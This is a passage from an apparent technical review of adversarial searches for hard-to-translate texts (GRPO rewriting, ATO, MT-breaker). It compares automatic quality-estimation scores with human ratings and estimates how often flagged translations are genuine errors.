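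GRPO probably made the collapse harder to reverse. From each rewrite's reward, it subtracts the average reward for a group of rewrites of the same text. Once every rewrite in the group repeats the phrase, they all receive the same penalties, which the subtraction cancels out.

Zogaj and colleagues chose the model from step 2,000 by monitoring grammar, naturalness, the number of topics and the frequency of word pairs. Choosing the version with the best guiding score would have given them one that produced the high-fives.

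At step 2,000, the phrase counts are similar to those in the original texts, as they report, but the phrases themselves are different. The original list contains everyday pairs such as "go to" and "feel like", whereas the model's list has "low key" 28 times, "real deal" 27 times and "dead set" 27 times. The model was already repeating some idioms by then, though not enough to spoil the texts.

### Nonsense and the held-out metrics

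Kalikman and colleagues show step by step how ATO-TwoPhase changed the news item about the Iraq Study Group. It first replaced "presented" with "banad", which is not an English word, and then "report" with "duo". Several swaps later, the text was "The sensitive shopping duo frontd its plate at leaving GMT today", and the first phase continued until hardly anything made sense.

A string like this has no correct translation, so it is hard to say whether Sentinel was wrong to predict a bad one. People who rated translations of real texts never had to score a translation of "frontd its plate", so Sentinel's predictions for the kind of string this search found don't mean much.

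The second phase restored readable English, and Kalikman and colleagues evaluated only the repaired texts. They had NLLB, TranslateGemma and Gemini 3 Flash translate the texts into five languages, then scored the translations with xCOMET and MetricX, neither of which had guided the search. Sentinel had guided it, so using Sentinel for the evaluation would have been circular. Both metrics are scaled from 0 to 1 here, and lower scores are worse.

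| Texts | Sentinel | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two words replaced by Qwen | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Two words replaced at random | not reported | 0.75 | 0.78 |

ATO-TwoPhase lowered xCOMET from 0.93 to 0.82, and the score fell for all three translation systems and all five languages. The scorers' bias against long texts can't explain the drop, because the average length hardly changed (17.3 words before and 17.2 after). Kalikman and colleagues also checked whether the search kept inserting the same few words, and found about the same variety of words as in the original texts. This is reasonable evidence that the search did more than exploit Sentinel.

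ATO-Direct's results are less convincing. For comparison, Kalikman and colleagues prompted Qwen to replace exactly two words so that the text would be harder to translate. ATO-Direct reached a far lower Sentinel score than Qwen, 0.02 compared with 0.18. On the held-out metrics, however, xCOMET was 0.86 for both and MetricX differed by only 0.02, so much of the extra drop in Sentinel score was probably gaming.

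A bigger problem is that random word swaps lowered xCOMET further than ATO-TwoPhase did in all 25 combinations of translation system and language that Kalikman and colleagues tested. The last row of the table averages the results for these swaps, in which a program replaced two words in each text with random common ones, without any search. Swapping in rarer words had a similar effect, with averages of 0.78 on xCOMET and 0.77 on MetricX.

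xCOMET and MetricX both give low scores to translations of broken English, so low scores from both may show only that a search has damaged the source, rather than that it has found difficult texts. ATO-TwoPhase texts have much lower perplexity than random swaps would usually produce, but people still found them rather ungrammatical, which presumably explains some of the fall from 0.93 to 0.82.

### Misjudged, unnatural or repeated

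A low score can mislead in three ways that are easy to confuse. The translation may be fine and the score wrong. The translation may be bad, but only because the source text is something nobody would write. Or a real failure on a natural text may appear so many times that it looks like many different failures.

Only the false alarm is metric gaming as defined here. The likeliest candidates are the topics that MetricX selected and GEMBA considered easy.

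Kalikman and colleagues give good examples of real failures on unnatural text. In one ATO-TwoPhase text, certain methods "will not mince to people who already have Type 1 diabetes". NLLB's German translation says that the methods are not helpful for them, which is fluent and sensible but doesn't match the English. Another text describes a man's girlfriend, "outside of the video footage", laughing as she filmed a fight. NLLB left out the whole sentence in Spanish, although it had translated the unmodified version correctly. Leaving out a sentence is a serious error however clumsy the English is, and it deserves a low score, but a developer can't learn much from it about how the system handles ordinary text.

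Sometimes the source text is so odd that it is unclear whether the translation failed. NLLB translated "cable" in "it was my cable to assist you today" with the Czech word for a telegram. Kalikman and colleagues count this as a poor translation. But "cable" can mean a telegram in English, and the source sentence makes no sense, so it is hard to name a better translation.

Repetition is easiest to see in the topic search. The passages in its hardest topic all explain the difference between prison and jail. In the examples Xu and colleagues print, the Czech and Chinese translations each use one word for both terms, and GEMBA scored both translations 40. These are real errors in translating natural English. But the topic is hard largely because the same distinction is lost in text after text, so fixing one pair of words could remove much of the difficulty.

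The usual automatic checks respond differently to each problem:

| Problem | Held-out metric | Check on the English | Count of repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | should disagree, unless it makes the same mistake | may find nothing | may find nothing |
| Real failure on unnatural text | should agree | should detect it, if the check itself is reliable | may find nothing |
| One real failure repeated | should agree | may find nothing | should detect it |

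A held-out metric therefore can't rule out the last two problems, and the other checks can't rule out false alarms. The high-fives text may involve all three. It is unnatural and repetitive, and CometKiwi may have scored it low because the Italian translation is bad, because CometKiwi handles repetition badly, or both. Zogaj and colleagues suggest overused phrases might point to real weaknesses in the translation systems, but left that analysis for later.

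## What did people find when they checked the results?

In three of the four studies, people rated translations of the texts produced by the search lower, on average, than translations of the original texts. The automatic scores had changed in the same direction. The drop in human ratings was large for the GRPO rewriter, very uneven for MT-breaker, and small enough to be chance for ATO. Xu and colleagues checked their topic search with other automatic scorers instead.

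### MT-breaker and the professional annotators

Zouhar and colleagues tested texts from MT-breaker runs that targeted Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 texts per method for Czech and 100 for German. Professional translators also translated the texts, and professional annotators assessed both the machine and human translations. The annotators marked errors as in MQM and gave an overall score as in ESA. Each translation has two human scores, one calculated from its errors and one that an annotator chose directly.

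The table gives the results for the machine's translations, averaged over the two languages. The second row is the blind baseline, in which a language model writes without seeing any translations.

| Texts | Gemini score | MetricX | MQM, rescaled | MQM error points | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed texts | 91.8 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 1.55 | 68.0 |
| Written from scratch, lowest of ten | 79.4 | 72.5 | 89.1 | 2.73 | 64.9 |
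| MT-breaker from a seed text | 73.9 | 78.1 | 86.8 | 3.29 | 65.3 |
| MT-breaker without a seed text | 46.9 | 57.4 | 81.1 | 4.73 | 54.9 |

The texts that MT-breaker wrote without a seed were the hardest to translate on every measure. With a seed, scores fell much less, by 18 points on the Gemini score, 10 on MetricX, 7 on rescaled MQM and under 3 on ESA.

The rescaled MQM scores are easier to understand as error points. MQM counts errors as negative points, and Zouhar and colleagues converted it with

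$$\text{score} = 100 + 4 \times \mathrm{MQM}$$

so a score of 81.1 means (100 − 81.1) / 4 = 4.7 error points. The factor of 4 fits the weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which gives 25 points to a translation too garbled for annotators to pick out individual errors. Such a translation would score 0 here. Compared with the seed texts, the texts written without a seed added 3.2 error points per translation, which is less than one major error. The rewrites of seed texts added 1.7.

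All of these scores run from 0 to 100, but a fall of 13 points on ESA doesn't mean the same as a fall of 13 points on MQM. The machine's translations of the seed texts got 93.8 on MQM but only 68.0 on ESA from the same annotators. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) includes an ESA prompt for GPT-4 that defines 66 as most of the meaning preserved with few grammar mistakes, and 33 as some of the meaning preserved. The Czech annotators also used very little of the ESA scale. Their averages for all four sets of texts, whether a person or the machine had translated them, lie between 51.9 and 58.9.

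MetricX is the fairest scorer to compare with MQM, because it predicts error points. For the texts written without a seed, MetricX scores fell by 35.7 in Czech and 14.8 in German, about twice the drops of 17.6 and 7.8 in the annotators' MQM scores. Some exaggeration is inevitable when a search keeps the lowest of several scores, but a scorer that rates strange English too low would also produce this gap.

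Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the annotators' results largely matched the scorers'. The same set is hardest on every measure, but the order of the next two depends on the measure. The texts written from scratch look harder than the rewritten seeds on MetricX, easier on the Gemini score and MQM, and about the same on ESA.

The kinds of error also changed. Mistranslations made up 18.5% of the errors annotators marked for the seed texts, and between 28% and 33% for the three generated sets. Unnatural or awkward style stayed at about 15% to 18%, which suggests that the annotators weren't simply reacting to clumsy phrasing.

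### Opposite results in Czech and German

The averages hide a large difference between the two languages. These are the results for the texts written without a seed:

| Measure | Czech, machine | Czech, human | German, machine | German, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini score | 56.6 | 66.1 | 27.1 | 45.6 |
| MetricX | 47.4 | 52.7 | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| MQM, rescaled | 72.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
| MQM error points | 6.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
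| ESA | 51.9 | 56.3 | 57.1 | 53.5 |

In Czech, the machine's translations had three times as many error points as the human ones. The professionals translated these texts about as well as the ordinary seed texts, where their translations had 2.5 error points. The texts were therefore translatable, which makes this the best evidence in the four studies that a search found a weakness of the machine and not just a text that is impossible to translate. The ESA scores also support this, though the gap is only four points.

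The Czech human translations are also the clearest evidence of undeserved low scores. Annotators found slightly fewer errors in them than in the human translations of the seed texts, but MetricX scored them 28 points lower (52.7 against 80.9) and the Gemini scorer 20 points lower (66.1 against 85.8). MetricX's scores for the machine's translations fell by 36 points, and most of that fall would probably have occurred even if the machine had translated the texts well. MT-breaker did find texts that the machine translated badly, but MetricX gave those translations low scores mainly for some other reason. Perhaps professionals translate wordplay freely and MetricX scores free translations as inaccurate.

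In German, by contrast, the machine did about as well as the professionals, with 2.5 error points against 3.1 and an ESA score of 57.1 against 53.5. But the Gemini scorer gave the machine's translations only 27.1 and the human translations 45.6, compared with 88.6 for human translations of the seed texts. Two thirds of the fall in the Gemini score remained when a professional did the translating, so most of the fall comes from the texts or from the way the scorer handles them.

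Annotators marked few errors, which suggests that the scorer was too harsh. However, their ESA scores for the human translations were 26 points lower than for the seed texts, which suggests that the texts had no really good translation. It is hard to say which explanation is right, and both may be. An annotator may find no particular error in a correct translation of a text that makes little sense and still give it a low overall score. In either case, the 27.1 is very weak evidence of how well the machine translates into German.

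The remaining gap between the two Gemini scores is probably a result of selection. The scorer put the human translations 18 points above the machine translations, although annotators rated the human translations slightly lower. MT-breaker had kept these texts because their machine translations scored badly. The human translations were made later, so their scores didn't affect which texts were kept.

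Zouhar and colleagues see very little difference overall between the human and machine translations, and infer that texts that are hard for machines are also hard for people. This fits the German results but not the Czech ones. They also suggest that a language model might write texts that are hard for people in particular because it may imitate web pages about translation difficulty, which mostly discuss human translators.

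### The texts that translators left out

The translators left some of the English texts untranslated, and the annotation includes judgements that some were untranslatable. The share was 0.5% for the seed texts, 1.5% for the rewritten seeds, 4% for the texts written from scratch and 28.5% for MT-breaker without a seed. The last figure is the average of 4% for Czech and 53% for German.

The method that writes from scratch can produce contrived English. One example is a paragraph about a "grizzled grackle" in which nearly every important word begins with "g". Another is a slightly rearranged piece of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Translators attempted nearly all the texts of this kind, so the few they refused may have been even stranger.

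The scores don't explain the difference between 4% and 53%. MT-breaker wrote separate texts for each language, so the German set may have relied more on wordplay. The German translators may also have given up more readily, in which case the 53% partly reflects their working habits.

All the scores in the language table cover only texts that people did translate, which in German means 47 out of 100. Annotators also assessed the machine's versions of the other 53, so it is possible to check how representative the 47 are:

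| German texts written without a seed | Gemini score | MetricX | MQM, rescaled | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 that people translated | 27.1 | 77.7 | 89.8 | 57.1 |
| 53 that people left out | 60.7 | 67.6 | 85.2 | 54.7 |

The Gemini scorer gave far higher scores to the group that annotators rated slightly lower. MetricX also rated that group worse. Two averages are not much evidence, but they give no sign that the Gemini score distinguished good translations from bad ones within this set. Over all 100 texts, the Gemini score averages about 45 instead of 27.

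The missing texts also bias the comparison in favor of the human translators. They presumably skipped the texts they would have translated worst, while the machine had to translate everything. Even so, the professionals did no better than the machine on the German texts they didn't skip.

They affect the combined averages too. Zouhar and colleagues appear to have counted every translated text equally for the two scorers, which gives Czech, with 96 texts, twice the weight of German, with 47. For MQM and ESA they appear to have counted the languages equally. With equal weights throughout, the averages for texts written without a seed would be 41.9 instead of 46.9 on the Gemini score, and 62.5 instead of 57.4 on MetricX. (The combined ESA scores for these texts, 54.9 for the machine and 54.5 for people, also look swapped, since averaging the two languages gives 54.5 and 54.9.)

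The rewritten seed texts are probably more useful to a developer, because translators could handle nearly all of them. Here the effect depends heavily on the language:

| MQM error points | Seed texts | Rewritten seed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Czech, machine | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Czech, human | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| German, machine | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| German, human | 1.1 | 1.4 |

In Czech, the rewriting made the texts harder for both the machine and professionals, but more so for the machine. In German, it added 0.6 error points to the machine's translations, or about one minor error in every two texts. The Gemini score for the same translations fell by 17 points.

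Zouhar and colleagues report these human scores without confidence intervals, so small differences between them may be noise. The most important differences, such as 6.9 error points versus 2.3, are large for sets of nearly 100 texts, but a few badly garbled translations could account for much of them.

### Ten German speakers and the GRPO rewriter

Zogaj and colleagues recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English. They drew 50 English texts from WMT25 and gave each annotator a random 30. Each text appeared in three versions, in random order: the original, a rewrite by the untrained Llama model, and a rewrite by the trained one. The annotators also saw NLLB's German translation of each version. They rated the English for grammaticality and naturalness, and the translation for accuracy, all from 1 to 100. This produced 300 ratings of each version, or about six per text.

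Training used only Italian translations, so German was new to the rewriting model. For comparison, the last column gives the CometKiwi scores of NLLB's Italian translations for all of WMT25.

| Version | Grammaticality | Naturalness | Translation quality | CometKiwi, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 0.63 |
| Untrained model | 74.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 0.64 |
| Trained model | 67.1 | 60.0 | 41.3 | 0.51 |

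Human raters and CometKiwi agreed that the untrained model's rewrites were no harder to translate than the originals and that the trained model's rewrites were much harder. A quirk in how CometKiwi scores Italian couldn't have lowered German speakers' ratings of German translations. Of the three human evaluations, this is the strongest confirmation that a search lowered translation quality and not just the score.

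The 15.2-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although Zogaj and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the average ratings of individual texts had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two sets of 50 texts would have a standard error of 4 points. The fall is nearly four times that.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this test. The German translations came from NLLB, one of the two systems that the model had learned to defeat in Italian, so the test covers a new language but not a new system. The NLLB version listed in the paper is also small, with 600 million parameters, and annotators gave its translations of the original texts only 56.5. A stronger system might translate many of the same rewrites correctly. The 50 texts also came from the training set, WMT25.

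The annotators rated the trained model's rewrites lower than the originals for both grammar and naturalness. Automatic checks had given the opposite result. A grammar checker had counted fewer errors in the rewrites (1.4 per text against 3.5), and a language model had rated them as more natural (87.2 against 82.0). That language model was the same Llama model that Zogaj and colleagues had started from when they trained the rewriter, so it may well have scored that style of English as natural.

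### Does less fluent English explain the fall?

Zogaj and colleagues reject the explanation that the rewrites are hard to translate only because they are worse English, for two reasons. First, translation quality fell by 15.2 points, much more than naturalness (7.1) or grammaticality (2.6). Second, the trained model's least fluent rewrites were not the ones with the worst translations. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.17 with grammaticality and 0.20 with naturalness, neither statistically significant.

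Comparing the sizes of the falls proves little on its own, because a one-point drop in naturalness could lower translation quality by several points. The correlations between grammaticality and translation quality for the other two versions give a rough idea of how much the two change together. They were 0.48 for the originals and 0.59 for the untrained model's rewrites. If the ratings on both scales are about equally spread out, a one-point drop in grammaticality goes with a drop of roughly half a point in translation quality. The 2.6-point drop in grammaticality would then explain a fall of about 1.4 points in translation quality.

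If naturalness has the same effect at the higher rate of 0.59, its loss of 7.1 points would explain another 4.2 points. Together the two would explain less than 6 of the 15.2 points, and even that total probably counts some of the effect twice. The untrained model's rewrites are consistent with this. Annotators found them 2.7 points less natural than the originals but rated their translations slightly higher.

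The argument from the low correlations is weaker. With 50 texts, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.4, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

A lack of correlation between naturalness and translation quality within the set of rewrites also doesn't rule out lost naturalness as the cause of the fall. Suppose the trained model puts one odd idiom into every text, making all the rewrites a little less natural and all the translations worse. The idioms would cause the whole fall, but the correlation could be zero because every rewrite has the same fault. A better test would compare each rewrite with its own original and check whether the texts that lost the most naturalness also lost the most translation quality. Zogaj and colleagues collected the ratings for this test but don't report it.

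Lost fluency therefore probably explains some of the fall but not most of it. It is hard to separate completely from difficulty of translation. For example, "Another swell shot at slumming it", from the rewrite about Meghan, sounds slightly odd and is hard to translate largely because few people would put it that way.

### Thirteen annotators and ATO

The human evaluation of ATO used fewer source texts and found a much smaller effect. Kalikman and colleagues recruited 13 annotators from their academic network and used five versions of each of 25 seed texts. This time they used a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB to translate all 125 texts into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic. Annotators rated the English for grammaticality and plausibility (how likely the text would be to appear online) and the translations for quality, all on scales from 1 to 5.

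The last column averages NLLB's xCOMET scores over the same five languages. These scores come from the larger automatic evaluation of 200 texts.

| Version | Grammaticality | Plausibility | Translation quality | xCOMET, NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 ± 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 ± 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Two words replaced by Qwen | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 ± 0.29 | 0.77 |
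| ATO-Direct | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 ± 0.32 | 0.80 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 ± 0.28 | 0.77 |

The ± values mark 95% confidence intervals. For ATO-TwoPhase, quality fell from 3.8 to 3.4, and the intervals overlap (3.49 to 4.11 for the originals and 3.12 to 3.68 for the ATO texts). Two overlapping intervals can still hide a significant difference, so it is better to calculate the interval for the difference itself. Treating the two sets as independent gives

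$$0.4 \pm \sqrt{0.31^2 + 0.28^2} = 0.4 \pm 0.42$$

which just includes zero. Both sets come from the same seed texts, so a paired comparison might be more precise. The fall is probably real, but Kalikman and colleagues describe the texts as "substantially harder to translate", and these ratings don't establish that. For ATO-Direct, the fall is only 0.3 and the interval is slightly wider.

For ATO-TwoPhase, annotators' ratings of the English fell four times as much as their ratings of the translations, the reverse of what Zogaj and colleagues found. Grammaticality fell from 4.0 to 2.4, on a scale where 4 means minor imperfections and 2 means major grammatical problems that disrupt the text. Plausibility fell from 4.4 to 2.8. Broken English could easily account for the whole effect here.

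Measured by perplexity, the ATO-TwoPhase texts were as fluent as the originals (68.5 against 69.3), while the ATO-Direct texts were far less fluent (224.9). Annotators, however, found ATO-Direct's English better than ATO-TwoPhase's. ATO-TwoPhase had optimised perplexity directly in its second phase, so this looks like another case of gaming, this time of a language model's measure of fluency.

xCOMET and MetricX both indicated a large drop in translation quality for the texts in which Qwen had replaced two words, but annotators found none. The xCOMET score for NLLB on these texts was 0.77, as low as on ATO-TwoPhase's, while people rated their translations at 3.9, slightly above those of the originals. MetricX's predicted error for NLLB rose from 3.3 points for the originals to 5.5 for Qwen's versions and 6.0 for ATO-TwoPhase's.

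This could be a large-scale false alarm, but 25 texts are too few to be sure. Given the confidence intervals, the translations of Qwen's versions could be about 0.3 points worse than those of the originals, close to the 0.4 measured for ATO-TwoPhase. The 200 texts in the automatic evaluation may also have been harder than the 25 that people rated.

Agreement between the annotators was moderate. Kalikman and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.18 for grammaticality, 0.28 for plausibility and 0.79 for translation quality. After they adjusted for some annotators giving higher ratings than others, the values were 0.41, 0.41 and 0.51.

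The adjustment raised agreement about the English but lowered it for translation quality. One likely reason for the drop is that NLLB translates some languages better than others. If everyone who rated Icelandic gave low scores and everyone who rated Spanish gave high ones, the unadjusted figure would count this as agreement. The adjustment removes most of that difference, so the adjusted figure of 0.51 is probably the better measure of whether two people agreed on which translations within a language were worse. With 13 annotators for five languages, most languages can have had only two or three raters.

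Human ratings are the best evidence available, but Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) warn in *Last Translation Benchmark* that they can be inconsistent, subjective and hard to replicate. Nonsense in the source text, such as "it was my cable to assist you today", makes these problems worse.

### Why the averages don't give an error rate

None of the three studies reports what share of the selected texts had a translation with a genuine error. An average can't supply it. The texts that MT-breaker wrote without a seed added 3.2 error points per translation, or about 320 points for every 100 texts, and very different results could produce that total:

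| What happened to 100 translations | Extra error points |
|---|---|
| 13 became too garbled to assess, and 87 stayed the same | 13 × 25 = 325 |
| 64 gained one major error, and 36 stayed the same | 64 × 5 = 320 |
| all 100 gained about three minor errors | 100 × 3 = 300 |

In the first case, most of the texts that the search selected revealed nothing new. In the last case, every selected text revealed something new, but the errors were small. Some translations of the seed texts already had errors, so the search may not have caused a given error in the translation of a selected text, even if the error is real.

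The annotators for MT-breaker marked individual errors, so Zouhar and colleagues could use their existing data to count the translations with at least one major error. Annotators in the other two studies gave only overall ratings, so someone would have to reread those translations and decide whether each one contains a mistake.

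## What share of flagged failures are genuine errors?

A developer who gets 100 texts from a search wants to know how many of the translations are actually wrong, which average ratings can't show. The number the developer needs is the precision of the search:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged translations with a genuine error}}{\text{all flagged translations}}$$

A translation counts as flagged if its score falls below a threshold or if the search returns its source text. MT-breaker returns the lowest-scoring of its 11 versions even when the system has translated all 11 well, so texts returned this way also belong in the denominator.

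### Calculating precision

Precision depends on three rates. The base rate $b$ is the share of all translations that are faulty. The detection rate $d$ is the share of faulty translations that the scorer flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of good translations that it flags. Together they give

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose a scorer detects 80% of faulty translations and flags 10% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 translations are faulty, it flags 80 of those and 90 of the 900 good ones, so 80 of the 170 flagged translations, or 47%, are genuine errors. If a better translation system makes only 20 faulty translations in 1,000, the scorer flags 16 of them and 98 of the 980 good ones, and the share of genuine errors drops to 14%.

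The scorer is equally accurate on both systems, but a smaller share of its flags are genuine errors on the better system because that system makes fewer errors. To reach 90% precision there while still detecting 80% of errors, the scorer would have to flag fewer than two in every 1,000 good translations.

Searching for hard texts should raise the base rate. It may also raise the false-alarm rate by moving towards odd wording or unfamiliar subjects that the scorer misjudges. Suppose the base rate rises from 10% to 30% while the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 40%. With detection still at 80%, the scorer now flags 240 faulty translations and 280 good ones per 1,000. Precision is then 46%, almost the same as before, even though real failures are three times as common.

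None of the four search studies measured precision, and it seems that no one has measured it for any other search guided by a quality estimation scorer. The MT-breaker ratings give a minimum for one set of texts. The machine's Czech translations of texts written without a seed averaged 6.9 error points. If a translation can lose at most 25 points, at least about 28% of these translations must contain some error, and the real share could be much higher.

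### How well scorers separate good and bad translations

*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) measures detection and false-alarm rates for scorers on WMT's 2023 data. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty translation gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

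Garland and Berger counted a segment as faulty if the human annotator had marked any MQM error in it, even a punctuation slip worth 0.1 points. By this definition, 799 of 1,177 segments (68%) from the top-ranked Chinese-to-English system were faulty, as were 398 of 460 (87%) from the lowest-ranked English-to-German system. Flagging segments at random would therefore give a precision of 68% or 87%, so a high precision is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an error. They also tried a cutoff of five error points and report very similar results.

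The scorers did worse on better translation systems. For Chinese to English, MetricX had an AUC of 0.813 on the lowest-ranked of three systems and 0.721 on the top-ranked one, while CometKiwi's AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.657. For English to German, the AUC of a GEMBA prompt that lists MQM errors fell from 0.833 to 0.690. Garland and Berger suggest that better systems will be harder for scorers to judge because their errors are subtler. Better translation can therefore reduce precision both by lowering the base rate of errors and by making the remaining errors harder to detect.

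Garland and Berger don't report precision, but it can be roughly estimated from their AUC values. If the scores of good and faulty translations follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.721 means that MetricX detects about 33% of errors when it flags 10% of good translations, and an AUC of 0.813 means a detection rate of about 49%. The table shows the resulting precision at three base rates.

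| Detection rate, with 10% false alarms | 68% faulty | 10% faulty | 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the example above) | 94% | 47% | 14% |
| 49% (MetricX, lowest-ranked system) | 91% | 35% | 9% |
| 33% (MetricX, top-ranked system) | 87% | 27% | 6% |

The example above was therefore optimistic about the scorer. Its rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.93, higher than any scorer reached in this study. The study's scorers date from 2023, however, and newer ones probably detect more errors.

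Applying these rates to the results of a search would also be risky. Garland and Berger point out that a scorer's detection and false-alarm rates hold only if the kinds of errors and good translations stay roughly the same. A search deliberately changes the texts, so it could change both.

### Flagged translations from Pali

*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) is the closest thing to a large check of flagged translations. Four language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, translated 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. The researchers flagged a translation if an embedding model placed it unusually far from three published human translations. This method needs reference translations, so it isn't quality estimation, but it raises the same question of whether a flagged translation is actually wrong.

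Of the 6,800 translations, 1,203 were flagged. A panel of three other language models judged 865 of these to be valid variations, 169 to have a minor error and 169 to have a major error, meaning one that would materially mislead a reader relying on the translation. The panel found some error in 28% of the flagged translations and a major error in 14%.

These are language-model labels too, but one of the authors, who has formal training in Pali, checked a sample of 300 translations. The panel missed about half of the errors the author found, and most of the missed errors were minor. The author's error rates suggest that about 33% of all 1,203 flagged translations have some error and 10% have a major one. Among the 200 unflagged translations in the sample, 19% had some error but only 1.5% had a major one. A flag was therefore a fairly good sign of a major error but a poor sign of a minor one.

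The share also varied widely between translation systems:

| Translation system | Flagged | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 224 | 12.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 257 | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 302 | 22.5% | 8.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 420 | 45.0% | 27.6% |

With the same method and threshold, a flag was nearly four times as likely to be right for Grok as for GPT-5.5. The formula predicts this if Grok makes more errors overall, and Grok also had more errors than GPT-5.5 in the author's sample of unflagged translations.

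Even the most extreme flags were not reliable for every system. Grok had 82 translations in the most distant group, and the panel found major errors in 74% of them. GPT-5.5 had 20 in the same group, of which seven had minor errors and none had major ones. A search returns only extreme cases, and with a good translation system many of those may be unusual but valid translations.

### Flags on a model's reasoning

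Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, had people check flags on reasoning traces, the text that a language model writes while it works out a translation. Qwen3-8B translated English sentences into several languages, and GPT-5.2 checked each sentence of the traces for mistakes. GPT-5.2 judged every trace five times, and Bao and Carpuat kept a flag only if at least three runs agreed.

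Three bilingual annotators per language then checked 30 examples in Urdu and 30 in Spanish. They answered separate questions about the flagged reasoning and the final translation:

| Majority judgement | English to Urdu | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged reasoning step contains an error | 176 of 189 (93.1%) | 29 of 58 (50.0%) |
| Translation contains an error that could mislead a reader | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |

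Only the first row shows the precision of GPT-5.2's flags. Mistakes in the reasoning don't always reach the translation. Annotators found that only 41% of the confirmed mistakes in Urdu did, compared with 84% in Spanish. Every trace in the sample had at least one flag, so a developer who treated any flag as a warning about the translation would have been right about 28 of the 30 Urdu translations but only five of the 30 Spanish ones.

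Bao and Carpuat describe the judge as pedantic about Spanish. Annotators said it flagged reasonable word choices and ambiguities that the English didn't resolve, such as whether a "garage" was a repair shop, and that it applied grammar rules more strictly than a native speaker would. The annotators were also more confident when they rejected its flags than when they confirmed them.

Pedantry explains part of the drop in precision, but most of it comes from Qwen making fewer mistakes in Spanish. The number of flags that annotators confirmed fell sixfold, from 176 in Urdu to 29 in Spanish, while the number they didn't confirm roughly doubled, from 13 to 29.

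### Precision in software testing

Software engineers have been checking flagged translations by hand for longer, but their tools use consistency checks instead of quality estimation. A tool makes a small change to a text, translates both versions, and raises a flag if the translations differ in a way they shouldn't.

*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) replaces one word of a sentence with a similar word and compares the grammatical structures of the translations. "I live on campus with smart people" and "I live on campus with tall people" should have the same structure in Chinese, but Google Translate's Chinese for the second meant "I live on campus, I am tall". The paper's tool, SIT, picks the altered sentence whose translation differs most from the original's.

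*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) introduces Purity, which checks whether a noun phrase gets the same translation alone as within a longer text. Both studies used the same 200 sentences from CNN articles, translated into Chinese. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) retested both tools on new translations, along with a method that matches corresponding words before comparing their meanings.

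| Tool and translation system | Year of study | What counts as a correct flag | Correct / flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIT, Google | 2019 | an error in either translation | 64 / 92 | 70% |
| SIT, Bing | 2019 | an error in either translation | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Purity, Google and Bing | 2020 | an error in either translation | 331 / 420 | 79% |
| SIT, Google | 2023 | an inconsistency between the two | 16 / 41 | 39% |
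| Purity, Google | 2023 | an inconsistency between the two | 60 / 136 | 44% |
| Word closure, Google, on Purity's pairs | 2023 | an inconsistency between the two | 61 / 101 | 60% |

The 2023 figures are probably lower for two main reasons. The definition became stricter, so a pair no longer counted just because one of its translations contained an unrelated error. Google Translate had probably also improved by then, which would lower the base rate. Badly formed test sentences can't explain the drop, because the researchers removed them by hand before testing.

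Precision also depends on the threshold. At its most sensitive setting, Purity flags a pair if a single Chinese character differs, and most of its false alarms were phrases with two correct translations. When it allowed two different characters, precision rose from 79% to 94%, but the number of flags fell from 420 to 122. At the least sensitive setting, all 13 flags were correct. *SemMT* (2020) found a similar trade-off between precision and the number of reported problems when comparing several tools.

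In the 2023 study, two people labelled every pair, including those that no tool had flagged, so all three rates are known. Of Purity's 456 pairs, 74 were inconsistent, a base rate of 16%. The word-closure method flagged 82% of the inconsistent pairs and 10.5% of the others, almost exactly the rates in the example at the start. Its precision was 60%, but that depends on the base rate. If translations improved until only 2% of pairs were inconsistent, the same method's precision would be about 14%.

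*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied consistency checks to language models on a range of language tasks, not specifically translation. People checked 967 flags and found that 62% were genuine faults. The sample included equal numbers from each combination of model, task and test, so the share among all flags may differ. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input, which is also a problem for searches that rewrite texts.

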